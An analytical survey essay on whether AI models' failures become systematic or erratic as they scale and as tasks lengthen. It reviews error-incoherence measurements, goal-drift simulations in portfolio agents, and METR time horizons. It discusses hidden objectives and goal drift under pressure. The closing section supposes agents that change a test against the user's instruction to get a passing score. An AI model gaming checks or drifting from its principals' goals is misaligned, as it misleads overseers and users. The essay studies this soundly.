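Bias is the distance from a target, so measuring it requires choosing a target. For the multiple-choice safety questions, Hägele and colleagues used the answer that the test's creators had labelled as aligned. A model that consistently disagrees with the label counts as biased, whether it has an unwanted goal or a reasonable objection to the label. A model that picks at random between two equally acceptable answers has a Brier share of 0.50 if only one of them counts as correct.

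The formulas also assume that the answer key contains no errors. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test many times and answers each question wrong in 5% of its runs. The inconsistent share of its error is 0.95. But if the key is wrong for five of the questions, and the model gives the same correct answer to those every time, they are marked wrong in every run and the share drops to about 0.46. A few faulty questions can make a model that pursues the right objective unreliably look systematically wrong, and the effect grows as the model makes fewer errors on the other questions.

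Hägele and colleagues also avoided using another language model to judge the results, to keep their targets clear. The tradeoff is that their measure provides little evidence about the open-ended work where an unintended goal would be most worrying, and where people may disagree about the right outcome.

### A narrower name

Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used for the share of error due to variance. RobertM accused the paper of sliding between this technical sense and the ordinary one, in which an incoherent person is confused or self-defeating. A commenter compared this to a habit that the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* had criticised in AI research. Researchers would name a new technical quantity after something familiar from human minds, then report discoveries about the quantity as if they were about the familiar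 thing.

A co-author conceded that the term had caused "a lot of confusion" and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author distinguished this from two other things people might mean by coherence: how few errors a model makes, and "in-context error consistency", or whether the errors within a single run are closely related. The model imagined in section 2, which settles on a new course in each run and keeps to it, would have consistent errors within each run but not across runs.

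The suggested name fits pass-or-fail tests particularly well. For these tests, one minus the share is the chance that, after one failure, a second run of the same test also fails. This is useful for deciding whether to rerun a failed task, but it covers much less than most people mean by a coherent agent.

Hägele and colleagues did not adopt the new name, but they revised both texts. The paper, the blog post and the abstract on the ICLR conference website now mostly use "error-incoherence" or "error incoherence". The blog post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may resemble industrial accidents. The team also added a paragraph on the method's limits, which mentions hidden objectives. A co-author apologised for the original post, explaining that the team had written it much more hastily than the paper.

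The revised paper still concludes that advanced systems will probably fail on complex tasks in inconsistent ways that "do not correspond to pursuit of any stable goal". A high share of inconsistent error supports the prediction of inconsistency, meaning that a second run would often turn out differently. It can't support the claim about goals, because an agent that gives in to the same temptation in one run out of ten also has a high share.

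## How errors change as models become more capable

Hägele and colleagues note in their blog post that both the bias and the variance in models' errors usually fall as models grow. The two expectations from section 1 differ on which should fall faster. A very capable model's remaining errors will be mostly inconsistent if bias falls faster, and mostly systematic if variance does.

Model performance tends to improve with size along a power law, so Hägele and colleagues measured a separate power law for each part of the error:

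bias² ∝ *N*⁻ᵃ  and  variance ∝ *N*⁻ᵇ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly squared bias and variance shrink, respectively. The ratio of variance to squared bias changes as *N*ᵃ⁻ᵇ, so error-incoherence (variance's share of the error) rises with size whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.2, and a model's squared bias and variance are equal, a model 32 times as large has a quarter of the squared bias and half the variance. Error-incoherence rises from 0.50 to 0.67 even though variance falls.

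### Easy and hard questions

The main experiment used the Qwen3 family of open models, which share one architecture, reason before answering and come in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,700 questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, 100 from each subject, 30 times each. The researchers sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by how long the largest model had reasoned about them. They treated long reasoning as a sign of difficulty because accuracy was lower on those questions and because the models tended to reason longer about the same questions.

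Larger models were more accurate in every group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias shrank at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance shrank quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on hard ones, where bias shrank faster. As model size increased, error-incoherence therefore fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They found a similar rise on the hardest questions of the science test GPQA.

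Another of their GPQA results suggests that model size has little effect on error-incoherence. On questions with similar reasoning lengths, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same level of it, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

Sorting the questions by the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning length may have biased the comparison between sizes. A model may reason longest when it is least certain, so the hardest group could contain unusually many questions that this model in particular answers inconsistently. The correlation between the models' reasoning lengths limits this problem, but sorting by the reasoning length of a model from another family would have been safer.

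### Why a better model can look more erratic

A rise in the share on hard questions is also what ordinary improvement would produce. Imagine a question on which a model wavers between the right answer and one particular wrong answer, and suppose it gradually gets better:

| Runs with the wrong answer | Share (Brier) | Share (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
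| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model keeps making the same mistake, only less often, but its error-incoherence rises steadily. The main results use the KL version, which rises faster and is close to 1 once a model that answers with a letter usually picks the right one (section 5). A model that goes from usually wrong to usually right on a hard question will therefore seem to switch from systematic to inconsistent failure. Accuracy rose fastest in the hardest group, so this effect could explain much of the trend there.

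The coding results fit this explanation. OpenAI's o3-mini performed badly on SWE-bench and had the lowest baseline error-incoherence of the models tested. Its successor, o4-mini, had higher baseline error-incoherence.

The fall on easy questions needs a different explanation, since fewer errors would normally push the share up. The share can fall only if the remaining errors become concentrated on a few questions. For example, if a small model misses each of ten easy questions in 10% of its runs, with answers scored as right or wrong, its share is 0.90. A larger model might answer nine of them perfectly and miss the tenth half the time. The error rate would be half as high, at 5%, and the share would drop to 0.50. The remaining errors may come from real gaps in the larger model's knowledge or from mistakes in the answer key, which cause a better model to be marked wrong more consistently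 (section 5).

Since "hard" here means hard for these particular models, the two trends may be stages of one process. As models improve, they would first become less consistently wrong on hard questions, which raises the share, and later get all but a few of those questions right, which lowers it. Nobody seems to have followed a fixed set of hard questions through enough generations of models to check. As a partial precedent, Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in networks retrained several times, variance can grow with model size before it declines.

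### Gemma3 and Llama3

Hägele and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other families, Google's Gemma3 and Meta's Llama3. Neither is a reasoning model, so the prompt told them to think step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma3, as it had for Qwen3, but not for Llama3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

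The extra results, for Gemma3 and Llama3, are less clean than those for Qwen3. On GPQA, the worked examples in the prompt showed answers without reasoning. Gemma3 and Llama3 often copied this format and skipped the reasoning, so the researchers removed the examples. Both families also gave some answers that the software couldn't read, which the researchers scored as if the model had given all four options an equal probability. Under the KL version, an unreadable answer has an error of 1.4 and a wrong letter has an error of 27.6, so unreadable answers add little error by comparison. Under the Brier score, an unreadable answer has an error of 0.75 and a wrong letter has an error of 2. If models of different sizes produced unreadable answers at different rates, this would affect the trend with size.

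### Teaching small networks to go downhill

Language models differ from one another in many ways besides size, and nobody can say exactly what objective they have learned. Hägele and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on a task with a single known objective, which was to find the lowest point of a mathematical function:

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

The position *x* has four coordinates, *b* is the lowest point, and the matrix *A* determines how steeply the function rises in each direction. The researchers chose a matrix with a condition number of 50, so the function curves 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. It resembles a long, narrow valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor, where getting down the sides is easy but reaching the lowest point is slow.

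They first wrote an ordinary program, an optimiser, to do the task. From a random starting point, it works out which way is steepest downhill, moves a distance of 0.005 in that direction, and repeats this 4,096 times. They recorded 20,000 of these paths, which gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the optimiser's next step, and held back a tenth of the paths for checking.

Next they turned the numbers into text. For example, −0.012 is −1.20 × 10⁻², which can be written as the five symbols −2120: the sign, the exponent and three digits. (The experiment used more digits.) Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, then learned to predict the symbols of the next step from a position, as a language model predicts the next word. They ranged in size from about 47,000 to about 5 million parameters.

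In the test, the researchers placed each network at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps from each. The network had to continue from wherever its own steps had taken it, whereas in training it had always started from a position on the optimiser's path. The researchers then measured how far the final positions were from the lowest point, giving more weight to distances in the steep directions.

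Larger networks predicted single steps better, with loss falling along a clear power law. They also followed the optimiser's path for longer, and the largest followed it almost perfectly. Small networks followed it for a while, then left it and got stuck, which limited their variance. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

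### Where the scatter comes from

The variance in this experiment differs from that in the other experiments because it comes from comparing runs with different starting points. The networks used greedy decoding, meaning that they always chose the most probable symbol, so a network that starts twice from the same point takes the same path both times. By the definition in section 1, all of its failures are therefore systematic.

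This changes what bias and variance can show. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, with the lowest point at 0, a network might start once at −5 and once at 5. If it always stops 1 short of the lowest point, it ends at −1 and 1. These average 0, so the network has no bias and its error is all variance, even though it made the same mistake both times. A network that never moved would also have no bias. If a network went to the same wrong point from both starts, such as 2, its error would be all bias.

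Low bias is therefore evidence that a network isn't heading for the same wrong point from every start, which is a reasonable test of whether it has learned the right objective. But high variance doesn't show that the network is erratic, because a consistent flaw, such as moving too slowly along the valley floor, could also leave it in different places depending on where it started. Measuring whether the networks tended to fall short or overshoot would help distinguish erratic behavior from a consistent flaw, as would running them with random sampling.

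The experiment also made the right objective unusually easy to learn. Every training path led to the same lowest point, so no other objective fitted the data equally well. The argument for systematic failure mainly concerns training that fits more than one objective, as in CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward (section 2). The networks also learned only by copying, so they never practised recovering from their own mistakes. Many agents instead learn from their own actions through reinforcement learning, which can teach recovery, so variance might fall faster in those systems.

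In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM concludes from his objection about ability (section 5) that the result provides approximately no evidence about superintelligent AI. David Johnston disagreed and took the result as evidence that models learn the right target first, though he was unsure how strong that evidence was. A co-author of the paper defended the use of small systems because scaling laws found in toy systems often continue to hold for intelligent models. That is a fair point about total loss, which researchers have tracked over a very wide range of model sizes. But the largest network here was only about 100 times the size of the smallest, and the result concerns a ratio of two parts of the error, which researchers have studied much less.

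### Counting the results

RobertM and the paper's co-author also disagreed about how model size affected consistency overall in the experiments. RobertM originally wrote that larger models were more consistent in almost every experiment. After Johnston pointed out errors in this reading, RobertM changed it to say that consistency stayed the same or increased in most experiments. He granted two main exceptions, the downhill task and Gemma3, but noted that Gemma3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise.

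The co-author replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. In two of the three settings in the paper's summary figure, the downhill task and the 2023 survey, greater intelligence clearly goes with less consistency. In the third, Qwen3 on MMLU, the relationship is mixed. The co-author concluded that greater intelligence does not *consistently* make errors on a fixed task less incoherent.

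Giving the three settings equal weight overstates the support for the co-author's side. The survey recorded people's opinions (section 3), and the downhill task measured differences between starting points. Only the mixed result comes from running language models repeatedly on the same questions. In those experiments, the share seems to stay flat or fall as models grow for most groups of questions, so RobertM's reading is closer to the evidence. The rises are mostly in the hardest groups, where they are small or noisy, and Llama3 shows no such rise on MMLU.

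This doesn't contradict the paper's more modest claim, that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate error-incoherence, but it does count against the stronger wording. Hägele and colleagues write both that larger models are "sometimes" more incoherent and that they are "often" so, and the evidence from language models supports only "sometimes". The results also give little support to the opposite expectation, that errors become steadily more systematic with scale, which clearly doesn't happen on hard questions.

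### Agents from 2024 to 2026

Hägele and colleagues tested models available in the summer of 2025, and no one appears to have published a replication with newer ones. The nearest substitute is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which measures a related quantity. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve activities such as searching the web and reading files, and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times.

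One of their measures is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks

where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The value for a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. (With only five runs per task, even an agent that succeeded by coin flip would average about 0.2.) This measure can give the opposite impression to error-incoherence. An agent that fails each task in 1% of its runs has an outcome consistency of 0.96, which is very good, and an error-incoherence of 0.99, nearly the maximum. Outcome consistency reflects whether a repeated run is likely to turn out the same way, while error-incoherence reflects whether a failed run is likely to succeed the second time.

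Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all the models, including the newest. Their overall reliability score combines consistency with how well agents cope with rephrased instructions and technical faults and how well they judge their own chances of success. This score improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. But some aspects improved noticeably. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, and the most recent models broke the customer-service rules less often. Across repeated runs, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

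Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is the formula for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds on 10% or 90% of its runs has an outcome consistency of at least 0.64, but one that succeeds on half its runs can score 0. A model that nearly always fails will therefore look consistent, and will at first look less consistent as it improves. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one is only partly independent.

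The study's settings may also have hidden some progress in consistency. The study turned off random sampling wherever possible, so that any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding in the hardware and the load on the company's servers. Reasoning models don't allow this, so they ran with their normal settings. Four of the seven models released since November 2025 were reasoning models, compared with two of the eight older ones, so the newer group faced a harder test of consistency. Reasoning models were still generally more reliable. The study is good evidence that recent agents often succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, but weaker evidence that consistency has stopped improving.

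### Wrong answers that models share

Occasional failures can still resemble one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Using only these questions avoids treating accurate models as similar merely because both are usually right. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

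Agreement was substantially higher between models that were each accurate, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. The researchers conclude that models' errors converge as their performance improves. One possible innocent reason they mention is that better models tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to being right. Accurate models may also get only the hardest questions wrong, and many of those could have one especially tempting wrong answer.

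This finding and the idea that errors become less systematic with scale can both be true of the same models, because the share of inconsistent error hardly depends on whether wrong answers resemble each other (section 5). For example, two models could each be wrong in 10% of their runs on a question, with an error-incoherence of 0.90, and still choose the same wrong answer every time they are both wrong.

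When a model fails only occasionally, a user can often fix the error by running the model again. But a company gains less from having one model check another's work if the two make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues warn about this use, among others. Shared wrong answers do not imply a shared goal, since models that learned from similar text could pick up the same misconceptions.

### Consistent preferences

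The arguments in section 2 were mainly about preferences, and researchers have also measured how preferences change with scale. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of possible states of the world and checked whether the choices were consistent. Larger models expressed their preferences with more confidence and kept to them more often when the wording of a comparison changed. The rate of cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A as the pizza diner did, fell sharply with size, to below 1% in the largest models. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles.

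A utility function also predicted the larger models' choices more accurately. This is the trend one would expect from the coherence arguments, and it is the clearest evidence here that models become more consistent as they become more capable. Larger models also seem to leave fewer comparisons undecided, which bears on Thornley's point that an agent may have no preference between some options. However, the researchers treat confidence only as a proxy for complete preferences, and they acknowledge that a model could in principle choose decisively and still have randomly arranged preferences.

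These preferences may reflect a better understanding of human values rather than a stronger goal of the model's own. Larger models know more about which outcomes people generally consider better, and if a model simply reported this common ranking, its choices would also avoid cycles and fit a utility function. Researchers could test this by comparing the models' choices with people's, and by looking for consistent preferences on matters where people have no settled view.

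Choosing between described outcomes is also different from bringing one about (section 4). A model could rank profit above generosity in every comparison and still give away discounts in two runs out of five. It would look highly consistent in preference tests, but its errors across repeated runs of the shop would be mostly variance. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would need to measure a model's preferences and then check whether its failures in long tasks tend to favour the outcomes it ranked higher.

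## How errors change as tasks get longer

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was their most robust result, while model size had a mixed effect. When they fitted one formula to both factors for the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much more strongly than model size did.

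### Sorting questions by length

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which reason before they answer. The researchers ran each question at least 30 times, averaged the length of the runs, and sorted the questions into equal-sized groups from shortest to longest. They measured length in tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces) on the science test GPQA, and in agent actions on the coding tasks of SWE-bench. They then calculated error-incoherence for each group.

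The share rose with length on both tests, though at different rates. On SWE-bench, it rose fastest for o3-mini. Models also made more errors on the longer tasks. On pass-or-fail tests, this would normally lower the share (section 5), so the rise on SWE-bench is not a by-product of the formula. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with length, but variance grew faster.

The evidence from safety questions, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective, is weaker. Hägele and colleagues left out the multiple-choice question sets that showed no noticeable trend, so the results they present may look more uniform than the full results would. They show every open-ended set, and answers to these usually varied more when models reasoned for longer, but they measured only the variance, not the share of the error it accounts for.

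### Comparing runs of the same question

Questions that take longer are usually harder, so sorting them by length does not separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split each question's 30 runs at the median length, with about 15 runs in each half. Both halves contain the same questions, so they are equally difficult. They did the same on SWE-bench, measuring length by the number of actions.

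Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. This can happen when the extra work in longer runs sometimes fixes errors and sometimes introduces new ones. Suppose an agent's shorter runs always fail test A and always pass test B, while its longer runs fail A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Both sets of runs fail 50% of tests overall, but the inconsistent share of the error is 0 for the shorter runs and 0.42 for the longer ones.

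A critic on the LessWrong forum accepted the correlation but offered another explanation. On many questions, a long plausible argument may justify more of the answer options than a short one. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering.

The experiment can't rule this out, nor can it rule out that longer reasoning in some runs is a symptom of the model wavering between answers. When the researchers deliberately gave models more room to reason, error-incoherence fell slightly in most of them (section 9), which also suggests that length itself is not the cause. An unusually long run is a reason to distrust a model under any of these explanations, but the claim that thinking or acting for longer *causes* error-incoherence to rise depends on which explanation is correct.

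### How small errors compound

Long tasks can be difficult even if the model doesn't change along the way. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. For a 100-step task, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of completion from 37% to 90%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the longest task that an agent can complete with a given success rate *s*:

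number of steps = ln *s* / ln *p*

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement of less than one percentage point, easy to overlook in a test of single steps, therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

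However, compounding alone would not produce the rise in error-incoherence on SWE-bench. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate (section 5), so at 99% accuracy per step it would fall from 0.90 for a 10-step task to 0.37 for 100 steps and 0.05 for 300. The mistakes happen at random points, but in a long enough task almost every run contains at least one and fails, which counts as consistent failure under this measure. If the result is a number, such as a running total, the same random mistakes can instead increase the variance of the final answers.

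The formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake and that its accuracy is the same at every step. Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

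The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones had all the knowledge the task required.

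Accuracy also fell over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so each mistake counted only once. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so the length of the text was part of the cause. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors.

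"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" uses the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer becomes a more likely continuation of the text. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their context were all correct, but they too got worse as the errors in that context increased.

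Self-conditioning is one way that small random errors can make runs of the same model diverge increasingly. A run with an early mistake becomes more likely to make another, while a run that happens to avoid early mistakes stays accurate. This divergence is one of the conditions under which variance would dominate long tasks (section 3).

But the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that earlier turns may influence them less because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the record. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, while large models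 that answered without reasoning first could not get beyond about six.

The models in the error-incoherence experiments also reasoned before answering, so self-conditioning from one turn to the next probably doesn't explain why their longer runs were less consistent. Mistakes might still spread within a single reasoning trace. Hägele and colleagues cite a separate finding that removing failed lines of thought from a model's reasoning improves its accuracy, which suggests that models still recover poorly from their own errors.

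### Drifting towards another goal

An agent that adds up numbers has no competing goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, exposed agents to one and measured their *goal drift*, the tendency to move away from an original objective over time. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio and was told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No share served both goals. The agent then received news articles and emails from colleagues and investors containing arguments for the other goal, but no orders to change course.

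The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent invested in the right companies with the share it invested in them during a calm version of the simulation. If the share fell from 80% in the calm version to 60%, the drift was 0.2. They tested four models from 2024, with 20 different sets of market conditions and messages.

When the instructions only stated that profit was the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under pressure. Adding a few sentences that told the agent to completely ignore emissions removed most of this drift. Such instructions were not enough in a harder version, where the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Drift increased with the length of the profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal even after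 64. Failing to sell old shares was a more common error than buying new ones of the wrong kind.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Drift was much lower, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They then replaced only the agent's own past replies with meaningless sentences. The more of these sentences the record contained, the less the agents followed their instructions, which suggests they were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The researchers call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

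This drift adds to bias, because agents that had spent a long time pursuing profit tended to keep favouring it. A longer task can therefore make failures more systematic as well as more scattered. Some agents also seem to have lost track of the objective. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini at the end which goal it was following, it named a wrong or mixed one in most runs, so those runs are not clear cases of a model acting against an objective it understood.

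Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the simulation ten times on each model, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, every newer model kept to its goal for all 30 steps. The researchers then gave these models a portfolio that GPT-4o mini had managed for 30 steps while drifting from its goal, along with the full record of its decisions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. Most models also behaved quite differently from one run to the next.

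In the hardest version, models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and failed to switch back. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the portfolio back in line with the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. This resembles the gap between understanding and action in section 4, although unclear instructions may explain some of it. In a simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini consistently followed the goal only when told that its budget included the shares it already held.

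Menon and colleagues also tried changing the goal in the instructions after 15 steps while keeping the same model throughout. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal. Models in this test almost always followed one goal or the other completely, so these failures were almost entirely systematic. Results varied much more between runs in the takeover test, which used the same simulation. The content of the record seems to matter at least as much as its length.

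### A constant rate of failure

METR has collected the best-known measurements of how success declines with task length. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that compounding explains these results. Perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

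success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

If an agent's chance of failing is constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. The same assumption predicts the horizon, or task length, for any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon.

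Assuming a constant failure rate over the course of a task predicted the 80% horizon fairly well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The prediction was poor for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. That implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27.

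The model also fits people badly. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant rate predicts less than 1%. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it.)

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had used a more flexible curve:

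success rate = exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ)

Here *s* sets the overall time scale, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate stays constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people.

A *k* of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times as long as the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That is closer to METR's estimate but still longer. Ord had expected this model to have a lower *k*, more like a person's, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons. But Hamilton's estimate of its *k* was similar to those for other models. This puzzled Ord, though he noted that the data for any single model are noisy.

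### What a time horizon mixes together

METR's curves compare different tasks rather than one task at several lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such a curve is not enough to determine whether agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape as a failure rate that falls during each task.

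Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but its half-life is ten hours on half the tasks and ten minutes on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 93% of the time on the easy ones and 2% on the hard ones, for an average of 47%. On two-hour tasks, the average is 44%, while a single constant failure rate would give 22% (47% squared). The agent's failure rate appears to fall sharply only because it nearly always fails the hard tasks at either length. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but unequal failure rates, fitting the same kind of curve that Hamilton used gave a *k* of 0.53. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

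Horizons combine inconsistency with differences in difficulty in another way. An agent that completes each one-hour task in half of its runs has a 50% horizon of one hour, and so does an agent that always completes half of the one-hour tasks and never completes the rest. On those tasks, error-incoherence is 0.50 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

We can distinguish these agents by repeating tasks, and METR ran many of its tasks several times. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent. Much of a model's apparent unreliability at a given task length therefore comes from differences between the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't.

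In another analysis, Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. This was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the failure rate stayed constant throughout each task, four successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on an equally demanding four-hour task, so the horizon would be four times shorter. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix is the same at every length. If a model either always or never completed a given task, the two horizons would be equal. The actual figure lies between these extremes, so repeated runs of the same task have the same outcome more often than a constant failure rate would allow.

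Zhao used the same reasoning to test whether the failure rate falls within a task. The results suggest that it doesn't for the five leading models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. These conclusions also require assumptions that the data can't verify, including that runs of a task are independent. A technical fault that affects several runs launched together would make a model look more consistent than it is, so Zhao also made the comparison using only runs from different batches. If the result holds, it may be because failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or because human working time is a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI model. Separating these explanations would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

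### Fewer errors or steadier pursuit

Time horizons have nevertheless grown quickly. In 2025, METR reported that they were doubling about every seven months, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

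Growth like this can occur without agents pursuing their goals more steadily. By the compounding formula, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can handle tasks about ten times as long, even if its remaining mistakes are just as random as before. Hamilton's estimates fit this. According to Ord, *k* changed little as models improved, while the failure rate fell by a similar factor at every length. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents' consistency across repeated runs was still low in 2026 (section 6).

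Some evidence also points to steadier pursuit. Recent models keep to a goal under pressure that made GPT-4o mini abandon it, and reasoning stopped the Qwen3 models from repeating their own earlier errors. But several of the recent models that withstood this pressure drifted from the goal when they inherited another agent's bad decisions, which suggests that their steadiness depends partly on having a history without mistakes. An agent that rarely makes a first mistake will look steady on most long tasks, even if it can't recover from one.

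The time horizons alone don't show how much of the growth came from each source, because METR scores only whether an agent completed a task. An agent that fails in the tenth hour gets the same score whether it abandoned the user's goal or overlooked a bug. Distinguishing these failures requires reading what the agents did and checking whether their failures tend to produce the same outcome.

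## Whether knowing violations follow a pattern

An agent may fail to fix a bug because the bug is too hard. But if its user told it not to change the test that would have exposed the bug, and it changes the test anyway, a lack of skill doesn't fully explain its behavior. The two expectations from section 1 differ on whether such violations will consistently serve the same goal.

### Frequency and direction

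Suppose two agents each break an instruction in 10 of 100 runs. The first does so every time to get a passing score. The second does so four times for that reason, three times to finish sooner, and three times to please someone other than its user. Error-incoherence is 0.90 for both, since on a single pass-or-fail test it equals one minus the failure rate (section 5). But the first agent's violations all have the same purpose, while two of the second's picked at random share a purpose only about a third of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34).

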